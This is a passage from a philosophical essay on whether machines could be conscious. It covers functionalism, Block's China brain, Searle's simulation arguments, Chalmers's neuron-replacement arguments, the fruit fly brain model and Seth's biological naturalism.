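Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a system of two parts, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the previous value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the previous x and the input was 1. The output is x. The table shows one run, then the same run with y forced to 0 at step 1.

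| Step | Input | x, y without interference | x, y with y forced to 0 at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | – | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

A lookup table could produce the right output for every series of inputs, but it need not have any part that behaves like y, so there may be nothing to force to 0. Kanai and Ma also consider a circuit with a new pair of parts for every step. It gives the same outputs up to a fixed number of steps, but it also fails their test. Holding y at 0 throughout a run means intervening on one part of the original system but on a series of parts in the circuit.

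The definition therefore distinguishes Block's machine from Aunt Bertha even though their answers are equally good. Putnam had argued that functionalists could not make this distinction. The definition also excludes the rock, because Putnam's A and B don't correspond to anything that would respond to interventions as the program requires.

Kanai and Ma exclude Olympia by requiring that the parts supporting the conditionals help to produce the system's present state. They describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, although in Maudlin's story the arm does the work and the spares are idle. Their reply still applies to the spares. Both parts in their own example are active at every step, but in any given millisecond most neurons in a brain are not firing and most of a computer's memory is unused. If idle parts never count, a brain's organisation changes from one moment to the next. If some count,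 Kanai and Ma need to explain why an idle neuron does and a spare Klara, connected and ready to start, does not.

Bishop and Nasuto object that two systems could share all this causal organisation while only one of them, a living thing, had anything at stake in what happened to it. Kanai and Ma reply to biological objections in general that any feature of living things that matters to consciousness belongs in the organisation that a machine would have to reproduce, so critics must say what the feature is and why a machine could not have it. That is fair, but it doesn't show that causal organisation is enough for consciousness. Kanai and Ma assume that it is, and they acknowledge that their main theorem, that systems with the same relevant organisation have the same conscious properties, follows almost immediately from this assumption and their definitions.

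Kanai and Ma also leave open which level of detail matters. Both ways of grouping the voltages in Shagrir's gate seem to meet their conditions, as does keeping all three ranges separate. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal power over itself, selects the level at which a particular measure of that power is greatest. Kanai and Ma have no such rule, and they allow that one system might have experiences at several levels at once. Until someone justifies a rule, two investigators could agree on every physical fact about a machine and still disagree about how many minds its organisation should produce, and which ones.

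Their proposal also changes the thesis that supporters of strong AI have to defend. Kanai and Ma say that an ordinary computer may or may not have the required organisation, depending on its hardware and on what the software makes the hardware do. The claim becomes

∃K ∀x (x has causal organisation K → x has a mind),

where K covers a system's inner parts and their responses to intervention. A mind could still exist in silicon, but installing the right program would not guarantee one. An engineer would have to check whether the running machine had the right parts affecting one another in the right way.

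## A brain rebuilt from people or from silicon chips

Even if the engineer finds that a machine has exactly the causal organisation of a human brain, we can still doubt that the machine feels anything. Philosophers have explored this doubt by imagining brains that keep their organisation while their material changes. People's intuitions about these brains depend heavily on the new material. Many people can't believe that a crowd passing messages has experiences of its own, but it is also hard to believe that your own experiences would stop if surgeons replaced your neurons with equivalent chips, one at a time.

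### A stadium and a nation

In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a story called "The Game". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student repeatedly takes a binary number from someone nearby, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that thinking is "a higher form of motion of living matter" and that even a perfect simulation of it is not thinking.

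This argument has the same gap as the Chinese Room, because each student was only one part of the machine. A routine that translates a single sentence is also unlikely to be a mind.

In a 1974 talk at MIT, Lawrence Davis described a case closer to what functionalists claim. He imagined a giant robot containing offices full of people, connected by telephone lines. The people carry out whatever causal pattern a functionalist theory identifies with pain. If the theory is true, the robot is in pain, even though everyone in the offices may be calmly doing their job.

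The best-known version comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which describes a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons send signals to the muscles. A card on a bulletin board shows the system's present state. Each man carries out one entry in a machine table that describes you. For example, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. Block then replaced the little men with the billion citizens of China, equipped with two-way radios, and the bulletin board with satellites that everyone could see. For an hour, the nation would run an artificial body by radio and be functionally equivalent to you.

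Later versions usually have each citizen do the work of one neuron, phoning the people on a list whenever their own phone rings. This change is bigger than it seems. One person per neuron would take about 86 billion people, roughly ten times the world's population. One person per table entry would take vastly more, because the table needs entries for every total state of the system. In *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Sayan (1987) reports the Churchlands' reply that an adequate table would require at least 10 to the power of 30 million people. A system of a hundred million parts with two possible values each has about that many total states. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so we may learn little about it from an intuition about a billion people with radios.

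Block's argument requires only that such a system be possible, not that it be practical to build. He was concerned with qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a headache. If pain is a certain state in the table, the nation is in pain whenever it is in that state, so if the nation feels nothing, pain is not that state.

Block admitted that intuitions about such matters are suspect, since "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" doesn't look like a source of experience either. But he thought brains differ from crowds in an important way. We know that brains can have experiences because we have both ourselves, and we know nothing similar about crowds. Also, the designers built the crowd's robot to imitate us, so its winces are no evidence of pain. Block relied on the principle that we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence unless we have an independent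 reason to accept the consequence, a way to explain the absurdity away, or a good reason to believe the doctrine. He found none of these here, but said that someone could rebut his argument by explaining the absurdity away.

### Too many minds or too few

Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism, or attributing minds to things that have none. They had also accused those who identify pain with a brain state of chauvinism, or denying minds to creatures that have them. Block argued that functionalists could not avoid making at least one of these mistakes themselves.

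Block's miniature theory of pain shows how easily liberalism arises. A simple machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recorded "ouch" could have two states that cause each other and the outputs as the theory requires, but nobody would think it was in pain. A functionalist can add more common-sense beliefs about pain to the theory, but Block thought the little men could satisfy any such list. A functionalist could instead require the processes that psychologists discover in human beings, a view Block called psychofunctionalism. This rules out the simple machine, but it also rules out his intelligent Martians, whose psychology works differently from ours.

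| What a creature must share with us to be in pain | Whom the theory gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Dispositions to behave | Counts perfect pretenders |
| Causal roles known to common sense | Counts the little men |
| Processes found by human psychology | Leaves out the Martians |
| Chemistry of the brain | Leaves out anything without a brain like ours |

Block doubted that even psychofunctionalism could account for qualia. He imagined a system in which little men perform each basic operation that psychologists eventually identify, such as comparing or storing items. Every psychological theory true of us would then be true of the system, and Block thought we would have good reason to say it remembered things. But he saw no reason to say it felt anything, unless having qualia is just a matter of processing information.

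Putnam had tried to exclude cases like these by stipulating that nothing capable of pain can consist of parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires. He wanted to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. Block answered with a story in which tiny people in a distant part of the universe fly spaceships the size of our electrons and protons, and imitate those particles so well that the ships make up passable oxygen and carbon. If you settled there, breathed the air and ate the crops, after a few years you would consist mostly of spaceships. Block thought you would feel pain as before, because the electrochemical workings of your synapses, the junctions between neurons, would not have changed.

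This replacement is also gradual, and here Block's intuition is that the mind survives. He attributed the difference to how much of our psychology and neurophysiology the new system keeps. You keep all of it when the ships replace your atoms, but the little men need not share any.

### Water pipes and conscious neurons

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that reproduces the actual sequence of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story and answers questions about it. In this "brain simulator reply", they argued that if we deny that the machine understands the story, we must also deny that she does.

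Searle thought this was an odd thing for supporters of strong AI to say, because he had taken their central idea to be that we can understand the mind without studying the brain. He then changed the thought experiment so that the man in the room operates a large set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and eventually the answer comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks the two together do, he replied that the man could do all the firings in his imagination instead. Searle concluded that the simulation copies only the formal structure of the firings and leaves out the brain's causal power to produce thoughts.

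But the pipes have more than formal structure. If an engineer removed the man and let the pressure in each pipe work the next valve, the parts would affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. Searle can deny that this is the right kind of causal power, but that is the point in dispute. When the man only imagines the pipes, it is much less clear that any separate parts still affect one another in that pattern, so a functionalist can treat the two cases differently.

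The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's case now rests on an older intuition that plumbing can't think, rather than on what the man would fail to understand, since he only helps the water flow. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only squirts of chemicals, so if this intuition shows that the pipes can't think, it also shows that brains can't.

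In 1984 David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons is conscious and aware of being doused with chemicals, firing, and squirting chemicals at its neighbours. These neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produced a further mind that understood English, but they would be wrong. The story gives us a good reason not to judge a large system from the position of one of its parts. It doesn't show that the nation of China would have a mind, because it relies on our already knowing that Cole has one.

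### One neuron at a time

Zenon Pylyshyn put a different challenge to Searle in 1980. He imagined integrated circuits replacing more and more of the cells in your brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. You would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now. But on Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it", and your words would become noises that the circuits caused you to make.

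The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines gradual neuron replacement with the Chinese Room. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and surgeons install a remote-controlled artificial neuron beside each one that fails. Whenever signals reach an artificial neuron, a light comes on in Searle's room. Searle then follows his program to operate switches that make the artificial neuron release the right chemicals. Otto behaves as he always has, even when Searle is running most of Otto's brain. If Otto has stopped understanding what he says, when did that happen, and could he have noticed?

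Since Searle allowed that a different chemistry might do what brains do, he could accept that the chips might happen to work. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he described other possible outcomes. In one, your experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. A doctor holds up a red object, and you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice say that you see something red. In another, the chips fail and you gradually become paralysed.

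In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) used the replacement story to argue for his principle of organisational invariance. Under this principle, any system that shares a conscious system's fine-grained organisation and is in the corresponding state has exactly the same experiences. By "fine-grained" he meant detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thought the level of neurons would probably be detailed enough for the brain.

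His first argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon copy of your brain with the same organisation, feels nothing.
2. Then there could be a series of systems leading from you to Robot, in which each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last. Every chip has the inputs and outputs of the neuron it replaces, so the organisation stays the same throughout.
3. Somewhere in the series your experience either disappears at a single step or fades.
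4. If it disappears at a single step, replacing one neuron is enough to switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has such a sudden break in it.
5. If it fades, there is a system partway along, Joe, that is conscious but only dimly. At a basketball game where you would see bright red uniforms and have a throbbing headache, Joe sees pale pink and feels a slight twinge. He still says, and as far as his organisation goes also judges, that the red is bright and his head is throbbing.
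6. A conscious being who is rational and paying attention is not wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
7. So step 1 is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers did not offer this as a proof. He wanted to show what it costs to deny that Robot is conscious.

Searle's blind patient seems to avoid step 6, because she knows what is happening but can't say so. Chalmers answered that there is nowhere in her brain for this knowledge to be. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle would hardly say that the chips feel horror. Her new beliefs would therefore have to be unconnected to anything happening in her head. This seems right, and it also explains why Chalmers could ignore the paralysed patient, whose chips have failed to preserve the organisation of her brain.

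Step 6 is less secure. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers replied that something has damaged the way these patients form beliefs, while Joe reasons as well as you do. In 2023 Block objected that Joe's introspection goes badly wrong, so he isn't healthy in any ordinary sense. Chalmers can call him healthy only by assuming that health depends on organisation alone, and someone who ties experience to biology would not accept that.

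In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) challenges step 3 instead. Suppose that a vivid experience is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain. As the chips accumulate, the pattern keeps its shape, but it becomes less clear that it is still *brain* activity, just as a bronze statue becomes less clearly bronze as people gradually replace the metal with gold. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has your vivid experience or none at all. He doesn't have a dim one, and it is never true that a conscious being in the series is badly mistaken.

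Mogensen has to assume that consciousness has borderline cases and that parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Both assumptions are controversial. If the second were false, surgeons could replace just the neurons that handle vision and leave Joe with no visual experience but still insisting that he can see the game. Chalmers largely accepts the second assumption, so he can't easily object to it. But Mogensen only shows how a biological theory of consciousness could survive the argument, and does not give a reason to believe one.

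### A switch in the head

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where you see red. Chalmers's second argument is meant to exclude this too:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain sees blue where you see red.
2. Build the series again, and compare systems a tenth of the brain apart. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so at least one neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences.
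3. Take the silicon circuit that makes the difference within that pair. Install it in the system that lacks it, next to the matching neural circuit, with a switch that decides which of the two is in use.
4. Flip the switch back and forth. The apple on the desk turns from red to blue and back again.
5. The organisation is the same in both positions, so the person notices nothing and carries on as usual.
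6. It is extremely implausible that someone could look straight at such a change, with full attention, and miss it.

Chalmers assumes the unused circuit makes no difference to experience, much as Maudlin assumed about the idle spares in Olympia. The argument works the same way if the copy has no experiences instead of different ones. Chalmers acknowledged that it leaves a few gaps. For instance, a copy might see a very slightly darker red, since ten unnoticeable steps could add up to that difference.

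Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denied that the result is absurd. If exactly the same signals reach the front of the brain before and after the switch, introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience. Chalmers had argued that if we accept this, our experiences might be changing unnoticed all the time, since the molecules in our brains are always changing. Someone who ties experience to living neurons can answer that ordinary molecular changes leave the neurons' chemistry working as before, as in Block's story of the spaceships, whereas replacing neurons with chips does not. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the argument about fading the stronger of the two.

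### A law without an explanation

If both arguments succeed, they support a law:

∀x ∀y (x and y have the same fine-grained organisation → x and y have the same experiences).

Chalmers claimed only that this holds in worlds with our laws of nature. He accepted that fading and switching experiences are conceivable. He also accepted that his argument starts from the observed fact that some brains with a certain organisation are conscious. If a brain is conscious, the law implies that every exact copy of its organisation has the same experiences. It doesn't explain why that organisation comes with any experience, or which of its features produce the look of red. He called the position nonreductive functionalism, and noted that even a dualist about experience could hold it.

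This is weaker than strong AI, which says that having a mind consists in running the program. The conclusion is still striking, because Chalmers applied the same reasoning to people. If each neuron is replaced with a tiny person who does its job, the intermediate cases raise the same difficulties as Joe does. So the nation of China would be conscious if each citizen did the work of one neuron. Block had said that nobody had an independent reason to believe in the crowd's experiences, but this argument provides one.

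The neuron-replacement argument doesn't clearly cover the crowd Block described. His citizens share a single card that shows the state of the whole system, and each of them handles one entry in a table. No part of this system has to correspond to a neuron or affect its neighbours as a neuron does, so replacing a brain's neurons one by one would not produce it. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block that his original nation feels nothing.

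### Everything a neuron does

Both of Chalmers's arguments start from a chip that does everything a neuron does. He imagined tiny devices that turn incoming electrical signals and chemicals into digital signals, and turn the chip's output back into electricity and chemicals. When chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital connection can replace the devices between them.

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues that this picture leaves out most of what neurons do. Against Putnam's hypothesis of multiple realisation, Cao points out that a function limits what can carry it out, and that more complicated functions set tighter limits. Almost anything can hold a door open, but far fewer things can do several interdependent jobs at once, as neurons evolved to do.

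| In a living brain | What a replacement chip would need |
|---|---|
| Neurons fire and pass signals across synapses | Matching electrical and chemical outputs |
| Some branches of a neuron release chemicals without the whole cell firing | Many separate outputs, not just one |
| Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads between cells without using synapses | A way to detect and release the gas |
| ATP supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them | A way to handle ATP, although the chip runs on electricity |
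| Cells called astrocytes help to regulate synapses | A way to exchange signals with astrocytes |
| Activity changes how a neuron will respond later | The same changes, at the same speed |

Astrocytes are brain cells that researchers long regarded mainly as support for neurons. Cao cites experiments in which astrocytes directly controlled startle responses in fruit flies. Chalmers had partly anticipated this kind of discovery, saying that if such cells matter, the surgeons should replace them too.

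Existing artificial neurons are still far from meeting these requirements. Yeager's *Artificial Neurons Fire in Life-Like Patterns* describes silicon chips from a 2019 project that accurately mimic the electrical properties of nerve cells. The researchers built them by recreating the behaviour of ion channels, the passages through which charged particles enter and leave a cell. They copied two kinds of rat neuron, and according to The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*, they were using the device to modulate breathing and heart rhythms in live rats and sheep. So a chip can do useful work in a living body by copying a neuron's electrical behaviour, but Cao argues that this is only one part of what a neuron does.

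Cao's argument is about which materials could have the brain's organisation. It does not reject functionalism, and Cao says explicitly that it is compatible with Chalmers's principle. If nothing made of silicon can have that organisation, the principle remains true but never applies to silicon. Chalmers had made the same point about neurons whose function no chip could compute. This doesn't help supporters of strong AI, who need the organisation to be possible in other materials.

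On similar grounds, Godfrey-Smith (2023) sees more reason for ethical caution about animals very unlike us than about present-day computers, whatever programs they run. He makes the point in a talk on animals and AI, and credits Cao throughout.

### Finer and finer copies

A functionalist can answer Cao by describing the brain in more detail. If nitric oxide matters, the amount of it at each place becomes another component, with its own states and effects on the rest. Once every neuron has been replaced, the system no longer needs the gas itself. The chips could exchange numbers that rise and fall as the gas would have, just as Chalmers let digital connections replace the chemistry between neighbouring chips. In principle, the description can include any feature that matters because of its effects.

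The forum essay *Is the mind a program?* sets two conditions for simulating a brain on a realistic computer. The description of the brain has to be simple enough to run, which means leaving out almost all the physical detail. It also has to be causally closed, meaning that the present state as described is enough to predict the next one. If nitric oxide affects which neurons fire, a description that includes only firing isn't closed. Adding detail helps with closure but makes the simulation harder to run. Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

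However, a copy of the brain may not need that much detail. Coffee works largely by blocking receptors for adenosine, a chemical related to ATP that also carries signals in the brain. This changes how awake people feel, but nobody thinks it takes away their minds. Some of Cao's mechanisms may affect experience only slightly, or in ways that a rough average would capture. Cao is optimistic about machines reproducing a few narrow abilities, and doubts only that they could reproduce all the states and processes that make up an ordinary mind.

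Specifying the organisation in more detail also leads back to Block's dilemma. In a 1991 book, Andy Clark agreed with Searle that Schank's program understood nothing about restaurants, but defended a functionalism at the level of neural networks. He cited William Lycan's view that qualia may be missing from a system whose functional units are too large. Requiring smaller units is a natural way to exclude the little men, but the smaller the units, the fewer creatures share our organisation. Lycan himself thought it implausible to identify mental states with anything as specific as neuroanatomy. An octopus does not match us neuron for neuron, so if pain required our organisation at that level, an octopus could not be in pain. Putnam's original reason for preferring organisation to chemistry would then be gone. Chalmers avoids this result because he claims only that the same organisation is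 enough for the same experiences, not that it is necessary, which leaves open whether an octopus can be in pain.

The replacement argument also doesn't establish how much detail we must copy, since the reasoning about Joe doesn't depend on the chips being small. Suppose surgeons replace your whole visual cortex with one device that sends the rest of your brain exactly the signals it would have received from the cortex. The device only looks up stored responses, like Block's conversation machine. Assuming that other parts of your brain form your judgements about what you see, you will still judge that the uniforms are bright red. If you do see red, the organisation inside your visual cortex never mattered. If you don't, someone whose judgement is working normally can be completely wrong about seeing colours, and step 6 of the argument about fading is false. Chalmers could reply that you are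 now impaired, because the device has changed your organisation. But then he is defining impairment by organisation, as Block accused him of doing with Joe.

The replacement argument helps supporters of strong AI. Putnam gave little reason to think that organisation is enough for pain, but Chalmers gives one that doesn't depend on imagining what it would be like to be a crowd or a set of pipes. Anyone who says that experience would fade has to accept Joe's mistakes, and Mogensen's way out requires borderline cases of consciousness. But the argument supports only the claim that a sufficiently detailed copy of a conscious brain would be conscious. It doesn't establish how much detail is enough or which details matter. Until someone works that out, the argument gives no reason to think that a program is conscious if it does the same tasks as a brain in some other way, as Schank's programs did.

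## A simulated storm and a simulated brain

A computer can simulate a brain by calculating what each neuron will do next, which imitates the brain far more closely than Schank's programs imitated a reader. Searle thought that even a perfect simulation would not think. He wrote in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched or a simulated fire to burn the neighbourhood down, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

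Defenders of strong AI answer with the example of phone software that imitates a pocket calculator down to its logic gates. When someone types 2 + 2 and the software shows 4, it has actually added the numbers rather than just described an addition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a tikka masala simulated on a computer, which is not a tikka masala, with digital currency, which is real money.

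These cases differ because a simulation keeps the relations among the parts of a process and discards the material. Searle's comparison therefore needs four steps:

1. A simulation keeps the pattern of a process and discards its material.
2. A storm needs its material, so a simulated storm is not a storm.
3. A mind needs its material too.
4. So a simulated mind is not a mind.

Step 3 is the claim in dispute, and facts about storms do not support it, nor do facts about calculators count against it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), agrees with Searle's conclusion but concedes that a simulation of something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for that thing.

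Some philosophers reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to simulated people standing in it. Seth objects that this assumes simulated people feel things. He is right, but the claim that simulated people feel nothing is also an assumption.

The storm example does rule out one bad argument for strong AI. A weather simulation can be extremely accurate without making anything wet, so even a simulation that predicted everything a brain would do would not have a mind just because it was accurate.

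### A fly's brain in a computer

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly. They built the model from a wiring diagram of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, along with predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. That chemical determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

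Each neuron in the model has a voltage, which signals from other neurons push up or down. Between signals the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends signals of its own and resets. In outline,

new voltage = old voltage − leak + incoming signals.

Suppose the resting level is 0, the threshold is 10, and half the voltage leaks away at each step. A signal of 6 raises the voltage to 6. One step later only 3 is left, so another signal of 6 brings it to 9 and the neuron does not fire. If both signals had arrived together, the voltage would have reached 12 and the neuron would have fired.

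Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others became active. The model accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes in living flies and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would activate the motor neurons used in feeding, and the researchers confirmed this by using light to switch on neurons in real flies. The same model identified a circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

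The model did this with very little biology. All its neurons follow the same simple rule, whatever their shape, and their connections do not change with experience. It has no hormones, body or hunger, although a real fly feeds more readily when hungry. Its success suggests that wiring explains much of how a fly's brain turns a taste into a movement, but wiring is likely to matter most for fairly direct responses like these.

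The computer model of the fly's brain does not eat. But if the fly's brain does something like tasting sweetness, the model might do that too. Predicting more of the fly's behaviour would not settle the question, because the dispute is about whether simulated tasting is real tasting, as a simulated sum is a real sum, or is no more real than a simulated storm.

### Five levels of description

Chandaria and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, try to make that dispute exact. They ask how much detail about a system one can discard before losing something on which its experience depends. Let g be a way of describing systems that ignores some of their detail. If consciousness depends only on what g keeps, then

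g(s) = g(t) → s and t have the same experience.

The critical level for a phenomenon is the coarsest description that fits only real instances of it. A description of a storm that gives only the numbers for pressure and wind is too coarse, because it fits both the storm and the forecast. Computational functionalists hold that the program is the critical level for consciousness and that any finer detail is irrelevant.

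The framework has five levels. It keeps Marr's upper two, under different names, and divides his level of implementation into three, since theories that locate consciousness somewhere in the hardware disagree about where. Its users first estimate the chance that a system has, at each level, the organisation that theorists of that level consider sufficient for consciousness. They then weight each chance by their confidence that the level is the critical one:

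P(conscious) = Σ P(level *i* is critical) × P(enough organisation at level *i*).

Suppose two people agree on all the evidence about a simulated fly but disagree about which level is critical.

| Level of description | Chance that the simulation has enough | Functionalist's weight | Biologist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Computation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Causal structure of the physical parts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
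| Self-maintenance of an organism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Interaction of an organism with its surroundings | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the simulation is conscious | | 0.55 | 0.08 |

A better simulation could raise the probabilities in the first column, but it would not show which weights to use. Chandaria and colleagues assume that philosophical argument and research on known minds determine the weights, rather than facts about the system being assessed.

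They apply the method to a living fly, using made-up evidence. Their fly has all six of the features they look for in an organism, such as regulating its own internal state, but only four of the seven at the level of computation, because it does not monitor its own thinking. With equal weights on all five levels, it scores 0.913. A language model scores 0.397 on a generous reading of the evidence and nearly a hundred times less on a sceptical one. These scores illustrate the method and are not measurements of flies or machines. They depend heavily on assumptions, including an 80 per cent chance that a system with enough organisation at one level also has enough at the next coarser one.

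In a stricter version, that chance is 100 per cent. Anyone who locates consciousness at a coarser level must then be at least as confident that a system is conscious as someone who locates it at a finer one, provided they agree on the evidence. The reasoning is simple: if C₂ means that the system has enough at the level of computation and C₁ that it has enough at the level of behaviour, then

P(C₁) = P(C₂) + P(C₁ without C₂) ≥ P(C₂).

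But people with complete locked-in syndrome are conscious even though they cannot move at all. They have the right computation without the behaviour, so Chandaria and colleagues relaxed the rule.

Some theories do not fit neatly into a list of levels because they concern what carries out a function rather than the function itself. The framework treats these theories as indirect or direct constraints. An indirect constraint says that consciousness consists in a certain function, but that only certain materials can perform it. For strong AI, this would mean that functionalists are right about what a mind is and wrong only about what can be one. A direct constraint says that the material mechanism is itself part of what consciousness is, so a system without it would not be conscious even if it performed the same function. Functionalists would then also be wrong about what a mind is.

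### Searle's causal powers

Searle based his positive view on the observation that certain brain processes are enough to produce thoughts. If no program is enough, brains do not produce thoughts merely by running a program. He concluded that anything else that produces thoughts must have causal powers equal to those of a brain.

Searle called the conclusion trivial, and it is. A thinking machine would not need to weigh as much as a brain or bleed when cut, so its powers would have to equal the brain's only in the ability to produce thoughts. So the conclusion is that whatever produces thoughts must be able to produce them, which even a supporter of strong AI can accept. Searle's substantive claim is that no program is enough to produce thoughts, and he relied on the Chinese Room to support it.

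Searle left science to find out what else has these powers. He said that asking whether Martians made of different stuff could think is like asking whether something chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He also said that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, because duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects.

Searle made the same point about simulation with photosynthesis and lactation. Nobody supposes that a computer could produce sugar or milk by simulating the formal steps of these processes. But chemists know that chlorophyll absorbs light and passes on electrons, so they can test whether another substance does the same. Searle's theory lacks a comparable account of what brain tissue does to produce thought. When he wrote of the brain's "causal powers", he pointed to where an explanation might be found but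 did not give one, much like the doctor in Molière's play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Searle thought that people believe a computer simulation could produce a mind, though they would never believe one could produce milk, because they are still dualists at heart. René Descartes held that the mind is a substance separate from the body. Supporters of strong AI don't believe in such a substance, and many of them scorn dualism. But they do hold that what is essential to a mind has no intrinsic connection with the brain, since the same program could run on anything stable enough to hold it. Searle cites Joseph Weizenbaum's description of a computer built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. In Searle's view, only someone who thought the mind was independent of the brain could hope to reproduce the mind by writing programs.

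Putnam had supplied some evidence for this in 1967, when he remarked that a body and a soul together could be a probabilistic automaton. Functionalism is therefore compatible with dualism, but it doesn't imply it. Something can be independent of any particular material and still depend on matter. People can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces, with plastic ones or by post, but that doesn't make chess a substance separate from the physical world. Searle's charge correctly describes what strong AI claims, and it has some force against anyone who finds the claim natural without having a reason for it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

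### What living things do that computers don't

Later biological naturalists have tried to say which powers matter. Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not think consciousness requires carbon, and he thinks a machine that was alive in some relevant sense might be conscious. His case draws on predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain continually predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when the signals differ from them. On this view, what we see is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals.

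The brain also has to predict the state of the body. If blood sugar is lower than predicted, the brain can revise the prediction, or it can make the animal eat so that the prediction comes true. These predictions serve more to keep the animal alive than to find out what is there. Seth thinks this explains why emotions mainly feel good or bad, whereas visual experience presents objects in space. On his view, emotions reflect how well the animal is surviving, and visual experience is a guess about what is out there.

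A computer could do everything described so far. A robot might predict its battery's charge and look for a socket when the charge fell. If regulation explains why emotions feel good or bad, a functionalist can say that a robot with rich enough regulation would have emotions too.

Seth answers that living things regulate themselves at every level. Unlike a car factory, which does not make itself, a cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Neurons are cells, and their signalling is hard to separate from what they do to stay alive. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of chemicals that would damage them. A model like the fly's treats each firing as a signal, but some firings may also protect the neuron.

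If he is right, the brain has no natural division like the one between software and hardware in a computer. Engineers had to create that division. Ordinary computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that a program can still be run after any particular machine is gone. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called the alternative "mortal computation", in which a computation cannot be separated from the thing that performs it. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to keep computation separate from hardware in the way ordinary computers do.

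Computation in silicon can also depend on the physical details of the hardware. The engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design the layout of reconfigurable chips. Some chips worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to fix by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

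Seth's evidence makes it harder to assume that the brain has a program that could be extracted and run elsewhere, but it gives much less reason to think that consciousness would be lost if this were done. A machine might do what the brain does while using more energy. Seth points out that a digital simulation only approximates continuous processes, and that even one with the right outputs might produce them through different computations. But brains are noisy, so no mental state can depend on a voltage being exact to the hundredth decimal place. If a simulation's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, a functionalist could fairly ask what the simulation was missing.

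Seth also appeals to the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things resist falling apart. On this account, a cell keeping itself alive and a brain reducing its prediction errors both minimise a quantity called free energy. Physicists use the same name for a quantity that governs metabolism. Seth suggests that the two quantities are in some physical sense the same, which would tie perception directly to being alive. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute this.

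Seth distinguishes a weak and a strong version of biological naturalism, which correspond roughly to the indirect and direct constraints. In the weak version, consciousness depends on functions that perhaps only living things can perform, such as those involving electrical fields or exact timing. The steps of a standard computation have an order but no fixed duration, so a program could pause for a century between two steps and still be the same program. In the strong version, consciousness depends on the living material itself. Seth and thirteen co-authors proposed the framework with five levels, and they concede that it can only approximate this strong version, because Seth sees no clear line between a function and what carries it out.

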